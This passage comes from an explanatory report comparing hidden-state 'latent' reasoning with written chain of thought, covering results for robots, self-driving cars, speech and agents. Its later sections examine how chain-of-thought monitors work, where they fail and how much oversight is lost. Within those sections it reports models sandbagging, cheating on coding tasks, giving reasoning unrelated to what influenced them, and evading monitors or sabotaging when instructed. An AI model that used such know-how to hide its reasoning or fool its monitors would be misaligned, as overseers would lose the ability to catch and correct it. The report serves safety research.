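All three designs therefore need good written reasoning to train on before they can replace it with hidden states. Such reasoning is easy to find for school mathematics, but frontier models develop much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems that have no worked solutions. A developer could train a model to reason in writing first and convert it afterwards, but none of these studies tested that with reasoning thousands of tokens long.

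### Accuracy in larger models

Methods that chain latent thoughts have become less competitive as models have grown. Fan and colleagues compared LOTUS on GSM8K with the strongest of these methods in their tests, a combination of CODI and SIM-CoT.

| Model | Written reasoning | Latent thoughts in sequence | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
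| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

Coconut shows the same trend. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it raised accuracy only from 42.2% without reasoning to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to switch to latent reasoning because they have had so much training on language.

LOTUS stays close to written reasoning at all three sizes, but even the largest, at 3 billion parameters, is tiny beside a frontier model. Its six blocks cover only six steps, which is enough for 99% of GSM8K problems, and the model writes out any remaining steps. LLoCoT always uses 64 latent thoughts, however hard the task. A model that reasons in text can continue until it has finished, which matters for an agent whose next step may need ten tokens of reasoning or ten thousand.

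### Arguments for and against a general shift

Hao and colleagues argue that language is a wasteful medium for reasoning because a model spends nearly the same amount of computation on each token, even though most tokens only keep the text fluent and a few require difficult planning. Fan and colleagues' results support this, since latent thoughts saved the most time when they replaced full sentences. But the tokens that only keep text fluent are also the easiest for a draft model to predict and the first that a length penalty removes, so faster or shorter text can save some of the same time.

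Wang and colleagues argue that, regardless of speed, feedback lets the lower layers use results from the upper ones that haven't been written out as text, which an ordinary model can't do whatever its size or training time. They add that developers are running short of good training text, and that feedback lets a model learn more from each token in exchange for more computation. A developer might accept this tradeoff even if the finished model were slightly slower.

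The main argument against a shift to hidden states is that large models are affordable because they are trained in parallel. Even the approximations raise the training bill by 28% to 100%, which is a large sum for a frontier model, and they have so far worked only on models with about 2 billion parameters or fewer. Hao and colleagues accept that outperforming written reasoning generally would probably require major research into pre-training models to use latent thoughts.

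Developers could also combine written steps with hidden states. Hao and colleagues suggest that a model might outline its reasoning in text and fill in the details with latent thoughts. The model could then use latent thoughts for the parts that have parallel shortcuts, and text to carry results from one part to the next.

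## Where do tight deadlines already move reasoning out of text?

Tight deadlines have moved reasoning out of text mainly in research on robots and self-driving cars, where a decision may be due within a tenth of a second and written reasoning can take several seconds. Replacing the text with hidden states has made some prototypes 7 to 38 times as fast, with no obvious loss of accuracy. Other prototypes come close to these deadlines by writing faster, by writing while the machine moves, or by learning from written reasoning in training and leaving it out afterwards. Speech systems and software agents need hidden reasoning less, because they have either spare time to write or no fixed deadline.

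### Robot arms

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction, such as "turn on the stove and put the pot on it", and output movements. Some of these models first write a description of the scene and a plan, which helps them with unfamiliar tasks. Huang, Man and colleagues (2026) say in *Fast-ThinkAct* that robots need to make roughly 1 to 15 decisions per second, but that models with long written reasoning can take around ten seconds per decision.

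Fast-ThinkAct, developed at NVIDIA, replaces about 250 tokens of text with six latent thoughts. Training has four main parts:

1. A teacher model learns by reinforcement learning to reason in text, and produces both good and bad examples.
2. A student model produces six latent thoughts, one after another.
3. A small language model learns to turn the latent thoughts into text. Training adjusts the student until that text is more like the teacher's good reasoning than its bad reasoning.
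4. The student also learns to predict, all at once, five points that the robot's gripper should pass through. The teacher needs 60 to 70 tokens to write these out.

A separate model then turns the plan into movement. With 3 billion parameters, Fast-ThinkAct takes 805 ms per decision, compared with 5,674 ms for ThinkAct, an earlier model of the same size that reasons in text. Fast-ThinkAct is about seven times as fast, but still makes only slightly more than one decision per second. Its success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, is 89.7%, compared with 83.1% for ThinkAct.

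Most of that gain has little to do with hidden reasoning. The teacher, which reasons in text, scored 88.5%, and a version trained without any reasoning scored 86.9%. Latent thoughts clearly outperformed short text on three sets of questions about scenes and plans, where Fast-ThinkAct scored about 53 points with six latent thoughts. The teacher averaged 49.8 on these questions, but fell to 47.8 when a length penalty cut its reasoning to about 50 tokens, and to 46.3 when its reasoning was limited to six tokens.

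Computing the latent thoughts in parallel saves more time. *DualCoT-VLA* (2026) compares three versions of a robot model with the same main components. The version that wrote out its reasoning took 3,179 ms, the one with parallel latent thoughts took 83 ms, and the one with no reasoning took 76 ms. *VisualThink-VLA* (2026) replaces text with a small set of visual tokens that mark the relevant parts of the scene, and reports that the time per step fell from 8.4 seconds to 0.37 seconds.

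Hidden reasoning can also fail when the surroundings change. *More Than Picturing the Future* (2026) describes a robot whose latent thoughts depended on how its training scenes looked. When the scene changed, it succeeded in 6.7% of real-world trials. A new version, whose latent thoughts first work out what to do and how, following the stages of written reasoning, succeeded in 37.5%.

### Learning from reasoning without writing it

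A robot may not need either kind of reasoning at the moment it acts. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026), also at NVIDIA, trained three versions of the same model on the same data. The first learned no reasoning. The second wrote out its reasoning and used it to choose a movement. The third, TacitVLA, learned to write the same reasoning, but the part that chooses movements had no access to it, so the model can skip the writing when it acts.

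| | No reasoning | Reasoning written first | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: time per decision | 147 ms | 495 ms | 147 ms |
| Robot arm: success in altered scenes | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Driving: time per decision | 127 ms | 269 ms | 127 ms |
| Driving: score in simulation | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Pressing a button a set number of times | 7.7% | 73.3% | 74.3% |

The robot arm takes 250 ms to carry out five movements, so a 147 ms decision arrives in time but a 495 ms decision is too late. TacitVLA meets this deadline without latent thoughts and keeps almost all the benefit of written reasoning, probably because learning to write about a scene teaches the model to represent it better, and the improvement remains when the model stops writing. Models with latent thoughts may do well for the same reason, so other robot studies are weaker evidence that the latent thoughts themselves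 help. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) also moves all of a robot's reasoning into training.

The button task is different because the robot has to remember how often it has pressed. TacitVLA still keeps a written list of what it has done, but adds to the list while the arm is moving. The wait before each movement is

**time to choose the movement + max(0, writing time − duration of the previous movement).**

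On a similar set of counting tasks, choosing a movement took 127 ms and writing an entry took 93 ms. The movement lasted 800 ms, so writing the entry during it added no delay. Writing first would have increased the wait before the movement to 220 ms. The method works only for short notes, because if an entry took two seconds to write, the arm would stand still for an extra 1.2 seconds.

These were small models, with 2.5 to 3.9 billion parameters, and their reasoning was brief. A robot working out an unfamiliar repair might need to reason at length before acting. Lu and colleagues also timed the models on an H100, a data-centre chip that is probably faster than the computer in most robots.

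### A slow planner and a fast controller

Another way to keep written reasoning is to have a separate, slower model do it. That model looks at the scene and sets a goal, while a fast controller moves the motors many times for each new goal. Lu and colleagues list the robot maker Figure AI among those who use such a pair. The slow model can pass either text or a hidden state to the controller, so the design allows written reasoning but doesn't require it.

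The drawback is that the controller acts on old information. If the planner takes 5.7 seconds, as ThinkAct does, the controller may be following a plan based on camera images nearly six seconds old. The delay hardly matters when the plan is to fetch the red cup, unless someone has just knocked the cup over.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in self-driving cars, suggests varying the reasoning with the situation. A fast policy, with or without latent thoughts, may be enough for routine driving, while slower reasoning in language could deal with an unclear junction or a hidden hazard. The car then needs a reliable way to recognise such situations and a safe action to take while it reasons. *ThinkingVLA* (2026), which combines written and visual reasoning for robots, keeps this reasoning despite the delay. Its design already lets the robot act without reasoning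 in some cases, and its developers suggest that a later version could reason only when a step is complex or uncertain.

A single model can also write more efficiently. Lu and colleagues report that early robots with written reasoning made 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second, while the same design without written reasoning made 3 to 4. A later method narrowed the difference to a factor of 1.4.

### Self-driving cars

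NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, writes a short explanation of what is happening on the road before it plans a path. Each decision took 717 ms, while a self-driving car typically updates its path every 100 ms. *FlashDrive* (2026) reduced this to 151 ms and kept the text. At 30 metres per second, that cuts the distance the car travels during each decision from 21.5 metres to 4.5 metres. FlashDrive reuses computation from earlier video frames, generates the predictable parts of the reasoning faster, spends less computation on refining the path and stores the weights in fewer bits. Accuracy hardly changed, and the car had fewer collisions in simulation.

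In *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, Dinh (2026) made the reasoning step of the original Alpamayo about four times as fast. Most of what the model writes follows from how the car has been moving, so a lighter component handles the routine parts and the full model handles anything unexpected.

Other driving researchers have replaced the text. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025) describe LCDrive, which alternates between proposing one second of driving and predicting in hidden states how nearby vehicles would respond. It looks five seconds ahead this way twice before choosing a path. The proposals use the same tokens as the final path, so they are easier to read than the predictions about other vehicles.

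LCDrive's planned paths differed from a human driver's by 1.626 metres on average, compared with 1.650 for a model that reasoned in text and 1.762 for one that didn't reason. The researchers also report that LCDrive is faster than the text model. They write that it was more accurate in every type of situation, but in their results the text model was more accurate in 9 of 15, including changing lanes and reacting to a car that cuts in. LCDrive's overall advantage comes from general driving, which makes up 30% of the test. Across the other 14 types, both models averaged 1.78 metres.

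The comparison is uneven because the text model had far more training data and LCDrive had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. Without that stage, LCDrive's error was 1.668 metres. So the test gives no strong reason to prefer either form of reasoning for accuracy.

*ColaVLA* (2025) uses hidden states instead of text to understand the scene, pick out what matters, rethink and decide, because writing out these four stages is slow. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites two driving systems in which written reasoning sometimes made planning worse, and reports that latent thoughts also made it worse when they had no training targets of their own.

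The 100 ms target is also less strict than it looks. TacitVLA and LCDrive plan 6.4 seconds of driving at a time, so a car can follow its last plan while the next one is late, though it reacts more slowly to anything new. FlashDrive takes 151 ms with text and TacitVLA takes 127 ms without it, so both are close to the target, though the two studies used different models and chips.

### Speech

In conversation, people leave a gap of only about 0.2 seconds between question and answer, but a listener can start thinking before the speaker has finished. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Thought*, built this into FLAIR, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Earlier models of this kind output a token meaning silence at every step while the user was speaking. FLAIR uses those steps for latent thoughts:

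1. The model hears a fragment of speech and computes probabilities for the next token, as usual.
2. Instead of choosing a token, it averages the vectors for all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. (DiffusionGemma uses a similar average between its revisions.)
3. The average becomes part of the next input, together with the next fragment of speech.
4. When the model decides that the user has finished, it switches to ordinary tokens and starts to speak.

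During training, a second network that can see the whole conversation, including the reply, shows the model which latent thoughts would have been useful.

FLAIR's latent thoughts therefore replaced silence rather than written reasoning, and they saved no time. Replies began after 0.39 seconds on average, compared with 0.33 without latent thoughts. The benefit was better accuracy, which rose from 50.2% to 56.2% on MMSU, a test of understanding and reasoning in speech, and from 73% to 78% on one set of factual questions. On another set, TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 51.2%.

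A model can also write out its reasoning while the user speaks. At 100 tokens per second, it can write 500 tokens during a five-second question. Two earlier systems, SHANKS and Chronological Thinking, work this way. *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) goes further and keeps a visible stream of writing open while the model listens and while it talks.

Wu and colleagues object to writing out reasoning while listening because the user may stop speaking when the model is halfway through a thought, and because training examples are hard to produce. These objections are reasonable, but Wu and colleagues didn't test them. They left out systems that write while listening, because the systems were too specialised or their code, data or comparable results were not available. They did include STITCH, which writes reasoning while it talks. FLAIR did better on two of the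 three sets of factual questions that both systems answered, and STITCH did better on the third. The two systems use different base models, so these results are weak evidence about whether reasoning works better in hidden states or in text.

On another test, Google's commercial Gemini Live took 1.30 seconds to reply, compared with 0.43 for FLAIR. Gemini Live's pause is much longer than the ones people leave, but shorter than the 2 seconds after which replies begin to feel unnatural. The test doesn't show whether Gemini Live reasons before it speaks.

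### Software agents

Software agents rarely face a fixed deadline, but they reason on every turn, and many turns are routine. In *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning*, Jung, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose at the start of each turn whether to reason in text or in four latent thoughts. They trained the latent thoughts only through the agent's action, which had to match the action taken by a version of the model that reasoned in text.

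Reinforcement learning then teaches the agent when to use each form. If *f* is the share of turns with latent reasoning, the main part of the reward is

- 1 + 0.3*f* for a right answer
- −0.3*f* for a wrong one.

An agent that uses latent thoughts throughout gets a reward of 1.3 when it is right and −0.3 when it is wrong, while one that always writes gets 1 or 0. If text succeeds 80% of the time on a task, latent reasoning gets a higher average reward as long as it succeeds at least 69% of the time. If text succeeds 30% of the time, latent reasoning has to succeed 37.5% of the time to match it. Latent reasoning can therefore get a higher reward on easy tasks even if it is somewhat less accurate than text, but on hard tasks it has to be more accurate.

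The agents used latent thoughts on 91% of turns for a set of simple trivia questions and on 59% for a harder set. They wrote most on the first turn, when they had to plan the search, and much less once they were collecting information.

| | Search: tokens | Search: accuracy | Tool use: tokens | Tool use: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 236 | 42.7% | 760 | 86.1% |
| Text shortened by training (O1-Pruner) | 213 | 41.8% | 156 | 86.2% |
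| Latent thoughts on every turn | 112 | 40.5% | 87 | 88.8% |
| Latent thoughts or text, as needed | 133 | 41.7% | 117 | 89.2% |

(The search figures are for a model with 7 billion parameters, the tool-use figures for one with 4 billion.)

In tool use, most of the saving came from shortening the text. At 100 tokens per second, the original model would write for 7.6 seconds, the model with shortened text for 1.6 and the mixed model for 1.2. In search, latent thoughts cut far more tokens than shortening did, but the original model used only 236 tokens for the whole task, so the saving is about a second.

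The latent thoughts also seem to contribute little to accuracy. Using one per turn instead of four lowered it by only 1.1 points in search and 1.8 in tool use. Many of these turns probably needed little reasoning of any kind. Jung and colleagues didn't test coding or mathematics, where they expect extra written reasoning to be more useful.

### Groups of agents

Several agents that work on one problem normally send each other messages, and each has to wait for the one before it to finish writing. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, let them exchange hidden states. In the main version, a planner, a critic and a solver take turns:

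1. The planner produces a series of latent thoughts.
2. A small network converts these into a form that the critic, a different model, can take as input.
3. The critic adds its own latent thoughts and passes them on to the solver in the same way.
4. The solver's latent thoughts go back to the planner for another round, or the solver writes the answer.

The researchers trained only the connecting networks, which have about 13 million parameters, and left the agents unchanged. They compared this system, RecursiveMAS, with the same teams exchanging text. The table averages the accuracies and totals the running times for a smaller and a larger team, each on six tests in mathematics, science, medicine and programming.

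| | Average accuracy | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| Text, one round | 50.7% | 11.8 hours |
| Text, three rounds | 49.7% | 28.8 hours |
| Hidden states, one round | 54.2% | 9.9 hours |
| Hidden states, three rounds | 56.9% | 12.7 hours |

Zou and colleagues report that RecursiveMAS, which uses hidden states instead of text, is up to 2.4 times as fast as a text version, based on the average for three rounds. But extra rounds of text didn't improve the answers, so a user in a hurry would stop after one. Compared with that single round, one round of hidden states is 1.2 times as fast and three rounds of hidden states take slightly longer, so the gain in accuracy is more impressive than the gain in speed.

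The time saved probably comes from fewer forward passes. The benefit of latent thoughts levelled off at about 80 per agent, while the text teams often wrote thousands of tokens per problem. None of the tests had a deadline, so they show that agents can work together without messages, but not that any application requires it.

### Prototypes and products

Fast-ThinkAct, TacitVLA, LCDrive, FLAIR, RecursiveMAS and Jung and colleagues' agents are all research prototypes, and most of their results come from simulators or fixed sets of questions. Among related work, *DualCoT-VLA* and *More Than Picturing the Future* include trials on real robots, and *DriveFoundry* (2026), which describes a model called Xiaomi-Drive-o1, includes a field test as well as benchmarks. A successful trial doesn't show that a manufacturer would choose the design for a product, because that choice also depends on the cost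 of the chip and the ability to explain an accident.

Coding agents are the clearest example of products that still reason in text despite pressure to be fast. OpenAI and Anthropic sell a service that generates the same tokens faster. But people using coding agents can wait several seconds or minutes, so we can learn little from these products about what a robot with a tenth of a second to respond would need.

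## What does oversight lose when reasoning is shortened or hidden?

Overseers use a model's written reasoning to learn why it acted as it did, and they lose some of that evidence when the reasoning is shorter or hidden. Shorter text gives them less evidence even if the model's architecture stays the same. Hidden states can carry long chains of reasoning that never appear as text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, mostly because it writes less, and outsiders can't tell how much its architecture contributed. Keeping reasoning readable takes extra time, though faster decoding reduces the delay.

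### Why overseers read written reasoning

Developers use automated monitors, usually other language models, to read an agent's reasoning and actions and flag anything suspicious. Actions alone can be ambiguous. If an agent does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its actions may not reveal whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose, but its reasoning might. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that misbehaving models often state their intent outright, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

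Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning is informative. The first is necessity, since a task with a long enough chain of dependent steps forces an ordinary model to write some of them down. The second is propensity, a tendency to think out loud even when the task doesn't require it. Necessity is the stronger assurance, because training can remove a tendency more easily than a need. They mention length penalties as one kind of training that might cause a model to skip important steps.

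People can usually understand a model's written reasoning because models learn to write by predicting human writing and keep using words in roughly their usual sense.

Korbak and colleagues accept that a monitor could still miss misbehaviour. A model could write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. The necessity argument also weakens as models learn to do more in each forward pass. Astra's much longer time horizon without written reasoning suggests that they have.

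### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the necessity argument into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read. The three Google DeepMind researchers define it as follows:

1. Draw the whole computation as a network of simple operations, each with at most two inputs.
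2. Mark the points that people can read, such as written tokens.
3. Find the longest path from one marked point to the next.
4. Choose the arrangement of operations that makes this path as short as possible, provided the network stays a reasonable size.

Without the size limit, a giant table of every possible question and answer would make any computation look shallow. Finding the best arrangement for a real model is too hard, so published figures are upper limits.

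For example, take a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by its weights (1 step) and applies a simple function (1 step), for 2 steps. The second layer multiplies (1 step), adds four numbers in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), for 4 steps. The output multiplies (1 step) and adds (2 steps), for 3 steps. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

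The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. A token counts as readable if the model first learned it from material that people understand, and if developers haven't added outputs with no meaning that people understand or trained the model to use tokens as a code for something else. It still counts as readable if ordinary training later makes the text hard to follow.

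For a standard model with a width of 8,192 processing a text of 131,072 tokens, the Redwood Research team's formula gives a depth of 86 per layer, so a model with 60 layers has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160.

Written reasoning doesn't increase this figure, however long it gets, because the count restarts at each token. Written summaries, written memories and messages that agents send each other in text don't increase it either. If the model ran all its layers four times per token, the depth would be 20,640, while Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000. If the model instead had 1,000 latent thoughts in sequence, the depth would be about 5.2 million.

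Depth figures from different studies aren't directly comparable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. Sheffield and colleagues count more complicated operations as one step and get 1,922 for the same model's 26 layers (22 × 73 + 4 × 79). They therefore suggest that companies report depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, using the same method for both.

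### What faster methods do to the depth

The table applies the measure to the 60-layer model.

| Method | Change in depth | Depth | What an overseer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips, exact speculative decoding | None | 5,160 | All the reasoning |
| Parallel branches of text | None | 5,160 | All the reasoning, in several streams |
| Length penalties, internalised steps | None | 5,160 | Less reasoning, or none |
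| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens | None | 5,160 | Finished text and rough drafts |
| All layers run twice, with the runs overlapped | ×2 | 10,320 | Whatever the model writes |
| All layers run four times in sequence | ×4 | 20,640 | Whatever the model writes |
| Parallel latent thoughts, six rounds | About ×6 | 31,000 | The answer |
| DiffusionGemma, if its vectors are unreadable | About ×29 | 148,000 | Finished text and rough drafts |
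| 1,000 latent thoughts in sequence | ×1,000 | 5.2 million | The answer |
| Full-bandwidth transformer writing 10,000 tokens | ×10,000 | 52 million | All the text, but not the hidden states beside it |

(The DiffusionGemma row applies Engels and colleagues' ratio to the example model.)

Sheffield and colleagues discuss most of these designs. The entries for chips, speculative decoding, overlapped runs and parallel latent thoughts follow from their definition. For example, exact speculative decoding leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, so it computes the same function and has the same depth.

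Another design, abstract chain of thought, replaces ordinary words with an invented vocabulary. The model still produces separate tokens, but they have no known meaning, so each one adds a forward pass to the depth of serial computation that overseers can't read.

Under the tightest deadlines, a method that saves time by using few serial steps will stay shallow. If a pass takes 10 ms, a robot that has to act within 100 ms has time for ten passes, which gives a depth of about 52,000. The fastest latent designs for language models use even fewer passes, with two rounds in LLoCoT and six in LOTUS. When deadlines are looser, long hidden reasoning may still be fast enough to be attractive.

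But a method can be much faster than text and still have a very large opaque serial depth. Suppose 1,000 latent thoughts replace 10,000 tokens. At 10 ms per pass, the reasoning takes 10 seconds instead of 100, while the opaque serial depth rises from 5,160 to 5.2 million. The written chain was longer, but an overseer could read it at every token. Groups of agents that exchange hidden states can also be both fast and deep. If three agents each produce 80 latent thoughts in each of three rounds, the chain is 720 passes long. RecursiveMAS, which works roughly like this, was more than twice as fast as three rounds of text.

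Some designs add depth with almost no delay. Overlapped loops let a hidden chain go through the layers twice but barely slowed ByteDance's model. The full-bandwidth transformer was also almost as fast as an ordinary model, although its hidden chain can run the length of the text. Long reasoning is slow whether it is hidden or written, because every step needs a forward pass.

### What the measure misses

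The most important thing opaque serial depth fails to measure is the loss of text. A model that learns to do its working inside a single forward pass has the same opaque serial depth as before, because its layers haven't changed. GPT-2 Small would score the same before and after stepwise internalisation, although an overseer could follow its multiplication only while it still wrote out the working. TacitVLA, the robot model, would also score no worse for leaving out its reasoning when it acts.

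Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a number that developers can calculate before training. They recommend using the number alongside direct tests of monitorability and of what models can do without writing out their reasoning.

The measure is also little help in judging how well a model uses its layers. Astra did far better than OpenAI's other models on the first version of the variable-update test, and *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* uses this result to argue that stated depth is a poor guide to hidden reasoning.

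The measure is sometimes too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because it performs long sequences of operations that each take very little compute, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition. The measure can also fail to reflect changes in how agents communicate. If models already reason at great depth in hidden states, switching from text messages to hidden ones may barely change the score.

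Even readable tokens may not explain much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable stage of a computation is only a snapshot of it. Written reasoning often also explains the steps, because it imitates how people reason on paper. A text diffusion model can have the same depth without explaining its steps, since its drafts may change in many places at once.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. In most of the tests, Astra performs a task and a second model answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task. The second model sees only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. The score combines the share of cases with the behavior that the second model catches and the share of cases without it that the model clears,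 so flagging every case doesn't earn a high score.

Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra scored

- lower when the monitor saw only the reasoning, at most lengths of reasoning
- lower when the monitor saw everything, at most lengths of output
- higher when the monitor saw only the actions.

Most of the loss came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra was also more likely than the other model to write almost nothing. In three sets of tasks, including one on missing evidence in health questions, the gap largely closed when both models wrote more. In two others, Astra remained harder to monitor even with longer reasoning. Something in the prompt had influenced its answers, but its reasoning gave an explanation that appeared unrelated to that influence.

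Customers who choose a lower reasoning setting to get faster answers also leave a monitor far less reasoning to read.

Astra also has more control over what it writes while reasoning. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, it followed OpenAI's rules about that reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. This control makes Astra's reasoning less trustworthy as evidence, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so for its own purposes. When instructed to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded, though a sensitive monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly all of its sabotage in one set of tests. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text.

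OpenAI released Astra partly because it behaved better than Sol. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. That is encouraging, but some of the difference could come from behaviour the monitor missed.

### Did the architecture cause the decline?

In its system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it doesn't say the same about monitorability as a whole. OpenAI's Pachocki made that broader claim in a post quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, writing that monitoring was getting weaker "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

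*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool calls. Developers have to supervise those messages and calls, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. Models are also getting better at thinking about and controlling their own reasoning. And better pre-training has made them much more capable even when they don't write out any reasoning.

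Sheffield and colleagues reply that the cause is unclear and that greater depth could be a significant part of it. Even if Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4, OpenAI's other recent models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

Later evidence supports Pachocki's third reason but doesn't rule out Redwood's. OpenAI's November 2026 study linked reasoning without writing to better pre-training, but also found that some architectural changes helped. Pre-training therefore looks like the larger cause, though architecture may contribute. Comparing two versions of Astra that differed only in looping would show how much architecture contributes, but only OpenAI could do that.

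In December, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows. It also found that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

The two sides once agreed on what to do. Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, both co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues (TNW, 2026). After Astra's release, Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quoted Greenblatt calling Astra's ability to solve hard mathematics "entirely in its head" extremely concerning.

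### The time cost of readable reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The paper describes 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In almost all of them, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and answers. The results also suggested that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did little harm to monitorability, at least in the two training runs that OpenAI examined.

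OpenAI also trained a family of models of different sizes and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The comparison included only one training run for each size, and one of the models didn't fit the trend.

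OpenAI didn't measure how much longer a user would wait, but a rough estimate is possible. By Epoch AI's rough rule, a model a quarter as large writes twice as fast. Suppose the larger model needs 2,000 tokens at 10 ms each, and the smaller one needs 6,000 at 5 ms. They take

- 2,000 × 10 ms = 20 seconds for the larger model
- 6,000 × 5 ms = 30 seconds for the smaller one.

The more readable option adds 10 seconds. If it needed only twice as many tokens, it would add no time. If both models generated tokens 14 times as fast, the largest speed-up OpenAI advertises, the extra wait would fall from 10 seconds to 0.7.

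The monitor can cause delay too. It can read finished reasoning quickly, but OpenAI found that monitors do better when they reason for longer themselves. If a monitor writes 500 tokens at 100 tokens per second before approving each action, an agent that takes 40 actions waits an extra 200 seconds. A monitor that checks the work afterwards adds no delay, but it can't prevent an action.

Some safeguards add time only when someone needs them. OpenAI tried asking models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint, and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the replies. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. The reasoning helped more than the replies themselves, so a developer has to keep the follow-up reasoning readable too.

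A stricter safeguard is to have another model rewrite the reasoning every few steps, so that only its plain meaning gets through. If the first model still performs well, it probably isn't relying on a hidden code in the wording. Sheffield and colleagues expect frequent rewriting to require too much computation for ordinary use, because the server can't reuse its cache of the original text. The rewriting model also generates its version one token at a time, which could roughly double the decoding time. Developers could still use the method for occasional tests or especially sensitive work.

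### Can people read hidden states?

People can partly read some hidden states, especially when training has tied them to words. The logit lens, a simple method, treats a hidden state as if it had come from the last layer and lists the tokens it would make most likely. This method should work well on LOTUS because LOTUS trains each latent thought to predict a token of a written solution. Fast-ThinkAct, the robot model, trains a small language model to turn its latent thoughts into sentences. In both cases, the text shows what training encouraged the latent thoughts to express, but the latent thoughts may also contain other information that affects the answer.

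Natural language autoencoders use a different check, in which one part describes a model's hidden states in words and another tries to rebuild the states from the description. A close match shows that the words carry the information in the states. But Sheffield and colleagues warn that strong pressure to rebuild the states exactly could turn the description into an arbitrary code. A model that reasoned through such descriptions could seem to think in English while its words did not have their usual meanings.

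DiffusionGemma counts as shallow or deep depending on whether its vectors can be read. Sheffield and colleagues find Engels and colleagues' work on reading them useful, but predict that such methods will become less effective as models grow and don't expect them to fully replace written reasoning. They also suspect that even diffusion models that pass on only tokens will be less legible than models that write from left to right, particularly after heavy reinforcement learning.

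Latent thoughts could be harder still to monitor, because a model can hold several possible next steps in one state, as Coconut did on logic puzzles. Sheffield and colleagues expect models with extensive hidden reasoning to follow several lines of thought at once and to use concepts that people don't have.

Pachocki is more hopeful. He suggests training monitors with direct access to a model's internal states and combining them with monitors that read its reasoning. The internal-state monitors might detect deception without explaining every step. But they would have to work on models that write little, and developers would have less text to check the monitors' findings against.

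### Disclosure

Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers test monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when they train and release models. A developer might use an earlier version of a model if later training made its reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI has followed part of this advice by publishing results for Astra and several older models. It has also released test data and code so that other developers can report comparable figures.

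Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks for more. It covers all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Companies would

- report their models' opaque serial depth, with confirmation from outsiders
- test how well their models can reason without showing it, and let outside experts examine the results and run their own tests
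- publish a policy on architectures that could hide more reasoning, including how they would weigh monitorability against performance.

Outsiders could confirm the depth without seeing the architecture by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false claims. Including prototypes matters because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built a product around it.

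Redwood Research concedes that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest outweighs this. A single depth figure could mislead. Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement about Astra would be true even if OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops later. Redwood therefore wants companies to report the range of depths in use, and Sheffield and colleagues add that it would be useful to know the greatest depth at which a model works well.

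### Limits on hidden reasoning

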